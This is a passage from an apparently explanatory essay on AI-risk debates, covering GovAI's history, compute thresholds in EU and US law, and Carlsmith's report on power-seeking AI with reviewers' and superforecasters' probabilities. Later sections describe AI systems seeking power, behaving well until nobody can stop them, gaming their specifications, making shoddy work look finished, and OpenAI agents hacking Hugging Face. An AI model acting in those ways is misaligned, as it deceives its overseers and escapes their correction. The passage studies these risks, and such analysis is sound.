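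People who want a halt disagree about how to get one. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigners who focus on persuading individual researchers and companies to stop on their own. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resignations do raise the alarm. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain six months, which gives Alexander some support, at least on how much time unilateral action can provide.

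In November MIRI launched a public campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a short film intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. Its website, *Do not accept*, presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that neither the film nor the site defines superintelligence, and that the film never explains why it would threaten anyone. Another reader thought it was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies. MIRI has some evidence that its message can change minds. It comes from a survey of people's views before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard. The result may not carry over to cinema audiences, who will see only a short film before the feature, because the people surveyed had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

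## How GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute built research on AI governance

MIRI turned to policy in 2023, after its leaders decided that nobody would solve the technical problem in time. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute had started working on governance years earlier. They thought a technical solution might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to choose to use it.

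The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. At first it worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement and on global catastrophes. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and that its chapter on AI grew into the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Around the same time, Bostrom and two colleagues modelled a race between AI developers. If the first to finish takes everything, each developer has a reason to save time by skimping on safety, and better safety techniques do little good if the winner skipped them.

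In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined the Future of Humanity Institute to set up a programme on AI governance. A year later the programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI.

### Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe set out the new programme's research questions. He asked whether the people building and using advanced AI would have the incentives, time and training to do so for everyone's benefit. He imagined a leading AI company realising, a year after he wrote, that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. The research was meant to prepare companies and governments for that situation.

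Dafoe sorted the questions into three groups and compared them to parts of planning a new city. Work on the *technical landscape* covers what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what inputs, which is like finding out the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* covers what different groups want, mainly companies, governments and the public, just as people want different things from a city. *Ideal governance* is like the master plan, and Dafoe admitted that it was the least developed of the three. The agenda lists four possible catastrophes: a totalitarian state that AI makes very hard to dislodge, a war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong values, and competition so fierce that everyone gradually sacrifices what they care about to keep up.

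Dafoe also listed conditions that would make it easier for rival states to agree on limits. The states need to see a strong shared interest in a deal, trust each other reasonably well, and agree on what counts as compliance. Each must be able to check the other quickly, and cheating should neither greatly reward the cheat nor be disastrous for everyone else. He thought AI met few of these conditions well. One of the exceptions was that China and the West got on fairly well compared with the rivals in earlier arms races, though that judgement now looks less accurate. He also suggested that clever engineering might make compliance easier to check, and much of the later work on computing power builds on that idea.

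### Leaving Oxford

The governance programme grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 the team left the university and became an independent nonprofit to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute.

The rest of the institute stayed and shrank, although it had plenty of money. Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, but in 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the grant went unspent. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, and says that getting one small, already approved grant into the institute's account took 308 emails. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

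This is one side of the story, and Sandberg says his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford called the closure a difficult decision and gave no public reason. GovAI grew after leaving the university while keeping the same subject and main funder, which is some evidence that the university's rules were the main obstacle. This doesn't show whether the faculty had other reasons for wanting the institute closed. Oxford has continued to work on AI governance. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) describes the work of the school's AI Governance Initiative.

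### GovAI in 2026

GovAI's *Team* page lists 60 people in 2026. By job title, 27 do or direct research, six manage or edit it, and 27 work in leadership, policy advice, fellowships, recruitment and operations. Of the 27 who do or direct research, 17 are scholars or visitors, whose posts usually last a year, so GovAI is nearly as much a training school as a research institute. In 2025, about 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships and it accepted about 80.

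GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports spending of $11.9 million that year, almost twice the 2024 figure, and names four priorities for 2026. The risk management team studies how AI companies should write and follow their safety policies, which now includes complying with new laws in California, New York and the EU. The threat modelling team studies how somebody might use AI to attack an electricity grid, spread a computer worm or make a weapon. Two more groups work on US policy and AI's economic effects, especially on jobs. GovAI also planned to start work on military uses of AI and the automation of AI research itself.

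A 2025 report by Luca Righetti, then at GovAI, shows how the threat modelling works. AI companies test whether their models help people with dangerous biology, but the scores do not measure how many people might die. Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Using past cases and expert estimates, he calculated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. He estimated an expected 12,000 extra deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar middle estimates, all with wide uncertainty.

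### Why computing power looked governable

A government that wants to limit AI development needs something it can see and control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that this should be computing power, or *compute*. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI and four at GovAI. The paper gave four reasons for choosing compute.

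- Large amounts of compute are detectable, because the chips that train a leading model sit in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres in the world of the size class that probably trained GPT-4.
- Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Algorithms are much harder to withhold because anybody can copy them. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.
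- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs.
- Very few companies make the chips. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

Sastry and colleagues rated data, algorithms and human talent on the same four properties, and none scored high on any of them. They described how governments could use compute to see who is building what, with help from a register of advanced chips, and to steer resources towards beneficial projects. Governments could also use it to enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve a large training run before it starts. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable. They also warned that controls on compute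 could threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and would miss small specialised models with dangerous abilities.

Laws have so far mostly used compute in a simpler way, to identify which models need extra scrutiny. Governments can do this without controlling the hardware.

### From a formula to a law

The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

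training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

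6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Three well-known rules would all have covered this model.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it requires above the threshold | Status in December 2026 | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | 12 times the threshold |
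| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Report training plans and safety test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 | 1.2 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with more duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | 1.2 times |

The EU threshold creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut. The US order had a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters had considered small specialised models. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the order also covered hardware directly, by requiring reports on large computing clusters.

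The formula is ambiguous for many recent models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which DeepSeek-R1 was built, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, well above it. The lower figure is correct because it reflects the arithmetic the chips performed, but a regulator has to state which parameters to count.

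### Hooker's criticism and the defenders' reply

Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the language model company Cohere, wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She asked whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. She thought that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. She pointed out that no model in public use at the time met the US order's criteria, so the rule rested on a belief about future models and did nothing about harm from existing ones. Hooker concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

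Cohere turned the essay into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, which recommends thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere had a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but so did OpenAI, whose staff helped write the main case for governing compute, so these interests are weak grounds for favouring either side.

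Heim and Koessler (2024), who defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agreed that they are not sufficient and called them one tool among many. They thought it misguided to ask whether tests of a model's abilities would be better, because regulators can use both. Testing a model properly for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive, while a developer can estimate its training compute before training begins. Compute can therefore serve as a first filter that picks out the models worth testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first.

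A filter only has to be roughly right, so compute can serve as one even if, as Hooker argues, it is a poor measure of risk. But it can still catch too many models or miss risky ones, and there is some evidence of both.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI study by Kumar and Manning (2025), forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Its middle estimates were 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26. A fixed threshold can thus go from covering no models, as when Hooker wrote, to covering dozens in about four years, most of which will no longer be near the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, which is close to what Cohere had asked for, would cover a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 models a year.

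DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of a capable model that a compute threshold missed. It was among the strongest reasoning models in the world when it came out, yet its training used less than half the compute set by the EU threshold. Defenders of the threshold can reply that OpenAI had released a comparable model, o1, four months earlier, and that regulators were already paying close attention to OpenAI. Training compute seems to be a better guide to who will reach an ability first than to who will have it a year later, which makes it good enough for an early warning but much less useful for stopping a dangerous ability from spreading.

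### Computation after pretraining

Participants in the early debate assumed that nearly all the computation went into *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a great deal of computation for later training and for *inference*, which is running the model each time someone uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways in which this weakens thresholds based on training compute. More inference can make a model much more capable without further training. *Distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, can produce similar abilities with far less compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of pretraining but can change what a model does. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*,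 treat several of these as loopholes that lawmakers should close, but still think thresholds are worth having as an imprecise filter.

For later training, the task is mostly to count the computation properly. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model makes many attempts at a problem and training rewards the successful ones. If the trillion-parameter model in the example above wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter for each token, the writing alone would take 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in its total, and the EU Act counts computation that improves a model before its release.

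Inference is a harder problem. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. If a user lets the model make 100 attempts at a difficult task, with a million tokens of reasoning each, that takes 100,000 times as much computation and may well produce a far better result. Yet it is still only about one part in 600,000 of the computation used in the training run. Training thresholds would not cover it, and a regulator looking for inference on this scale would have to monitor an enormous number of ordinary customers.

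Distillation poses a different problem, because the small model's own training really does use little compute. Fenwick notes that the EU Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. Heim and Koessler had hopes for *effective compute*, which adjusts the raw count for improvements in algorithms. It would track ability more closely, but somebody would have to estimate those improvements, and the raw count was attractive because it needed no such judgement.

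Hooker was right that the link between training compute and risk would change. Her prediction that thresholds would fail is harder to assess, because their defenders never claimed that a threshold could reduce risk by itself. The EU threshold still brings the largest developers under supervision. But there are so few of these developers that a regulator could name them individually, and California's revenue test already partly regulates companies instead of models.

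### Technical AI governance

Governments need new tools if they want to know more than the size of a training run. *Technical AI governance* is the technical work that makes it possible to write, check and enforce rules about AI. It includes tests that a regulator can rely on, ways of tracing who made a model, and methods for verifying an agreement between states. MIRI's draft treaty would need those verification methods on a very large scale.

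Suppose a country has promised to use a data centre only to run existing models, not to train new ones. Inspectors want to check this, but the owner won't let them read its customers' data. A device on the network cables could record a *hash* of everything that goes in and out, which is a short string calculated from the data that in practice changes if the data does. Inspectors could later pick a few records at random and ask the owner to repeat those computations in a sealed room. If the hashes match, the owner has told the truth about that sample without handing over any secrets. Undeclared training would leave traffic that the owner could not reproduce from the declared models.

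One difficulty is that each side would suspect the other of tampering with the device's own chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* for April 2026 include a paper on fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster, without relying on processors that both sides trust, and another on verifiable chip manufacturing. Dafoe had hoped for this kind of engineering in 2018.

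People who work on AI governance come from both the technical and policy sides of the field. Apollo Research, for example, is best known for testing models, but its *Technical AI Governance* programme advises governments on regulating advanced systems.

### Whether adoption is evidence

Compute thresholds are probably the most successful idea from AI governance research, if success means getting into law. Their adoption by lawmakers is not necessarily a favourable outside evaluation of the research.

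The timing is a reason for caution about how much this research influenced the compute thresholds in law. President Biden signed the US order in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. GovAI researchers had already argued for regulating the development of advanced models, but the fullest cases for governing compute and for compute thresholds, by Sastry and colleagues and by Heim and Koessler, came out in 2024. US and EU policymakers could not have weighed those arguments before choosing their thresholds. California later adopted the US order's figure of 10^26, so the thresholds were not all chosen independently.

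Markus Anderljung of GovAI helped to draft the EU's code of practice as a vice-chair. The code describes how companies can meet their duties under the Act, and GovAI reports that other staff advised the Commission on the Act's scope. Governments have good reasons to consult people who know a subject, though some critics say that the field's funders bought this kind of influence. Either way, the Act is not an independent check on the researchers' work, because they helped to shape it.

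The repeal of the US order is no better as evidence about compute thresholds than its signing. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office because of an election, not new findings about compute. Anyone who counts the signing as evidence for thresholds would also have to count the revocation as evidence against them.

Legislators on two continents found compute simple enough to write into law, which supports Sastry and colleagues' claim that it is easy to measure and report. Testing whether a compute threshold also picks out the dangerous models would mean listing the models that turned out to have some dangerous ability and counting how many were above it. The EU now has part of the data, because developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses 10^25 operations and report serious incidents afterwards. But those duties apply only to models already classed as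 a systemic risk, so the Commission will have to look elsewhere for dangerous models that the threshold missed.

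## The Carlsmith report on power-seeking AI and its outside reviewers

Limits on AI training are justified only if very capable AI is dangerous enough. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, split one leading argument that it is dangerous into six premises and gave each a probability. Two groups of outsiders then gave their own probabilities for the same premises, so readers can see where they disagree with Carlsmith and by how much.

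### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines AI systems that might seek power as a means to something else. Like MIRI's argument, it uses the idea of *instrumental convergence*, which is that very different goals all give an agent reasons to gain and keep power. A power-seeking AI system would try to stop people from containing it, whereas a leaking nuclear reactor is only hard to clean up.

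The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness) systems. Such a system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to show what the system would gain from having power over people. The premises all have a deadline of 2070.

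1. *Timelines.* It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. (65 per cent)
2. *Incentives.* There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. (80 per cent)
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy. (40 per cent)
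4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power in unintended and very damaging ways, for instance causing over $1 trillion of damage between them. (65 per cent)
5. *Disempowerment.* Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. (40 per cent)
6. *Catastrophe.* That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. (95 per cent)

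Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could simply multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith told readers to treat this figure as tentative, since his central estimate varied with his mood between 1 and 10 per cent. Pessimistic figures for every premise gave about 40 per cent, and optimistic ones gave about 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent in the draft that reviewers read. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

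Carlsmith shared the worry that developers do not directly control the objectives a system picks up in training. But a system counts as safe here if it doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, even if its values are imperfect. Developers can restrict those situations and test the system beforehand.

The later premises depend heavily on *warning shots*, smaller failures that might frighten people into acting in time. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but far short of ending human control. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots, but he also expected careless developers to put pressure on careful ones.

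### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, chose the first group of reviewers. It approached some because it expected them to disagree, in either direction, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also sent an open invitation to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. It did not prioritise mainstream machine-learning researchers.

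Most reviewers filled in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked for objections and a rough probability at each step of the argument. They sent their answers to a colleague of Carlsmith's and could add private remarks that Carlsmith would not see. Twelve reviewers allowed their reviews to be published. Two of the twelve, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it.

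The named reviewers included Nate Soares of MIRI, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, and several philosophers, among them David Thorstad and David Wallace. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, were also reviewers. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which he updated as more reviews came in, collects their figures. Soares used a shorter version of the argument that leaves out incentives and merges the last three premises.

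| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for all three | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
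| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

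The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. The middle estimates lie between 2 and 3.5 per cent, a little below Carlsmith's own, but Open Philanthropy chose some of the reviewers for their disagreement, so they are not a representative sample of experts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was not one of the twelve, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 per cent and then revised it to about 4.

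The estimates for the separate steps are more informative than the totals, because two reviewers can reach the same total while disagreeing about nearly every step. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2 per cent. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, or that they would be hard to align, but thought they would very probably do great damage if both proved true. The engineer expected both but thought people would very probably prevent the damage.

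### What the reviewers objected to

Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of the probabilities he gave to alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and has since explained what he thinks is missing. He argues that almost any agent, even a toad, could better reach its goals with more power, but that this does not show the toad is disposed to overthrow humanity. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* applies this criticism to mathematical results that are supposed to support instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concludes that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough for the power-seeking argument to work.

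The distinction between benefiting from power and pursuing it is sound, and Carlsmith's argument needs the stronger claim, about pursuing it. But the lack of a proof is a reason to be uncertain, and assigning 0.1 per cent to alignment difficulty requires great confidence. Doubts about the argument that safe systems are hard to build can't justify that figure without evidence that they are easy to build.

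Garfinkel came closer to supplying such evidence by imagining an AI system whose trainers punish it for anything resembling violence and for using the training building's only fire exit. In a new building, the system uses other fire exits but still never hurts anyone. It is misaligned, since it does something its trainers did not want, but it has no tendency to seek power. Garfinkel also thought that human feedback was very unlikely to accidentally turn a helpful assistant into one that tries to take over the world, because people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour.

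Carlsmith agreed that training might remove the desire for power even if it left other flaws, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. He worried more about good behaviour with a bad motive than about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour. A system that wanted to learn as much science as possible might work out that it should behave well until nobody could stop it. By rewarding the good behaviour, its trainers would then reinforce this dangerous reasoning. He conceded that this was a fairly specific story, but said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

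Garfinkel also pointed out that some failures are unnatural for a product. Anyone could make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to an explosion. Carlsmith liked the example and replied that many people in the field see power-seeking as a natural failure for a system that plans. If they are wrong, he said, "things are really looking up".

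Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought the estimate much too low. He expected AI capability to rise in jumps, because a hundred thousand hours of trained programmers' work can achieve things that a million hours of six-year-olds' work cannot. An AI system might therefore go quickly from harmless to unstoppable, with little chance in between of failures that do serious damage but leave people able to respond. He also expected people to respond badly to any such warning shots. Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly persuasive but pointed out that many technologies improve gradually, as aeroplanes did after early flights of only a few hundred feet.

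Aschenbrenner (2021), answering the same questionnaire as Garfinkel, reached the opposite conclusion about correction. He wrote that China is already a very powerful and possibly badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, and that competition from other powers keeps it in check. The comparison assumes that something of similar strength will oppose a misaligned AI system, which Soares denied.

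Wallace disagreed mainly about timelines. He suspected that engineers would have to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system, and he doubted that they would teach it goals through anything as crude as training data. Carlsmith had assumed something closer to current machine learning, in which developers search for a system that performs well without understanding why it behaves as it does. Carlsmith's assumption has held up better so far, since deep learning has produced very capable systems whose goals developers still cannot directly identify.

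### The superforecasters

The charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, started the second review in 2022. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding, under a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters. Twenty-one superforecasters first worked alone on nearly the same questions that the earlier reviewers had answered. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) gives the medians of everyone's latest forecasts as of May 2023.

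| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith, multiplied so far | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought the first half of the argument, that APS systems would be possible, in demand and hard to align, was twice as likely as Carlsmith did. They put about a 10 per cent chance on power-seeking AI causing a trillion dollars of damage, not far below his 14 per cent. But they gave the last three premises together a probability of 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the disempowerment premise, because the superforecasters expected people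 to regain control even after a very costly failure.

They also put only a 40 per cent probability on permanent disempowerment being a catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded this as largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill is little help. Using his 95 per cent instead would more than double their overall estimate.

When the superforecasters gave an overall probability for all six premises, their median was 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives them 10 and 90 per cent, another 90 and 10, and the third 10 and 10. The median for each premise is 10 per cent, and multiplying those gives 1 per cent. But the three people's own overall probabilities are 9, 9 and 1 per cent, with a median of 9. A list of medians can describe a combination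 of views that hardly anyone holds. People may also think differently when they estimate the overall probability directly than when they go step by step.

Under the same contract, the superforecasters also gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6 per cent chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, compared with their headline figure of 1 per cent by 2070. The extra 130 years could easily account for the difference, so the superforecasters may have been more concerned about the longer run than the headline figure suggests.

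### Whether the steps themselves mislead

Soares and Kokotajlo both objected to the report's format, which splits the argument into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Yudkowsky had named the problem the *multiple stage fallacy*, in which someone can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can give too low a result because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If six premises should each get 95 per cent, the conclusion should get 74 per cent. A cautious reviewer who gives each premise 80 per cent will get only 26 per cent.

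The other is that people forget to assume the earlier steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments and companies have an even chance of turning out to be bad at handling dangerous AI. If they are bad at it, high-impact failures and disempowerment each have a 90 per cent chance. If they are good at it, each has a 10 per cent chance. Looked at separately, each seems 50 per cent likely, and multiplying gives 25 per cent. The correct answer is

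0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

because a world that has let the failures happen has probably shown that it is bad at this. Anyone who imagines the disempowerment premise in the world they expect, and not in the world the earlier premises describe, will give too low a number.

The reviews show signs of this. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the overall probability at 65 per cent. The superforecasters' figures also multiply to less than their overall estimate, 0.2 per cent against 1 per cent, though using medians could produce that gap without any fallacy. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

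The fallacy cannot explain most of the superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith. A dislike of extreme answers should have raised their 5 per cent estimate for disempowerment. Even if they had put disempowerment at 100 per cent, the product of their estimates would have been only 4 per cent, below his original estimate. They expected fewer serious failures than he did, and many thought that losing control might be acceptable.

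A list of premises can also leave out routes to disaster. Somebody might build an APS system without a strong incentive, perhaps out of curiosity, or accidentally release one that did not look attractive to deploy. A system that lacks one of the APS properties might also seek power. Carlsmith therefore called the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound, and thought adding a percentage point or two would cover the other routes. Lifland added more, putting the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35 to 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the six premises. Some of that difference could come from the misuse of obedient AI, which Carlsmith had deliberately left out.

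Lifland also thought that the premises draw attention to how one system might go wrong, when safety requires every developer to avoid the mistake. If ten developers each have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a disastrous release, and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten avoid it is only about 60 per cent. This is a good reason to raise the probability given to high-impact failures, but a weaker reason to abandon the list of premises, because a single overall guess can depend on just as many assumptions without readers being able to see which ones to dispute.

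### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly after the superforecasters' review. In *Superforecasting the premises*, he gave three reasons for not lowering it further. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him. He did not know how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. And he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does.

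The last of these is reasonable, because an expected result should change a person's mind less than a surprising one. But he accepted that having expected the result did not justify ignoring it. If higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried.

The complaint about the superforecasters' arguments is less convincing. Carlsmith himself suspected that successful forecasters' main advantage is judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to put in writing. Someone with that skill could write an unremarkable review and still give a more accurate estimate. Carlsmith also acknowledged that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already shared his concern. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger tournament found a similar unresolved disagreement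 between superforecasters and specialists.

### The evidence since

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, looked for evidence on the middle of the argument, where AI systems acquire unintended goals and seek power. The review drew on published research, a new database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk. An appendix matches the review's claims to Carlsmith's premises.

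The best evidence concerned *specification gaming*, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward rather than what their author meant. OpenAI rewarded an AI player in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course. The player went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Real products have done it too, including a healthcare algorithm that learned to predict spending as a stand-in for illness. It rated Black patients as less sick than they were because the health system had spent less on them.

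Hadshar found weaker evidence for goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge from them later, and no public example of an AI system seeking power. The case for power-seeking rested on conceptual arguments and formal proofs, the kind of support that Thorstad disputes. Hadshar judged the evidence overall "concerning but inconclusive", which is consistent with the fact that no experiment had yet narrowed the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

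By late 2026 the timelines and incentives premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the best agents beat most specialists at some kinds of research. Setting both premises to 100 per cent raises the product of Carlsmith's original probabilities from 5 to about 10 per cent, and the superforecasters' from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Carlsmith and the superforecasters never disagreed much about whether AI would progress rapidly, so five years of rapid progress has done almost nothing to settle their disagreement.

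Newer evidence on how hard alignment will be is mixed. Carlsmith has since left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues, much as Clara Collier does, that training on human writing gives AI systems concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, though he accepts that this does not guarantee good motives. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, another Anthropic researcher considers it increasingly unlikely that this early training alone produces a coherent misaligned system. The researcher worries more about later training on long tasks in the world, which may reward systems for acquiring resources and power.

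Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is gloomier about the systems people already use. It reports that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. This is close to what the alignment premise describes, since a system has to look attractive to deploy before its flaws can do damage. But Garfinkel's distinction still applies, because producing shoddy work that looks finished is not the same as trying to gain power. Experiments on scheming bear more directly on power-seeking.

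On high-impact failures, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the predicted behaviour than anything Hadshar could find in 2023, though it did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. In Carlsmith's terms it was a warning shot. He hoped that AI failures would prompt corrections, as accidents have made countries cut back on nuclear power. So far the companies have not slowed down, despite the appeal from their employees.

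## The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of experts and superforecasters

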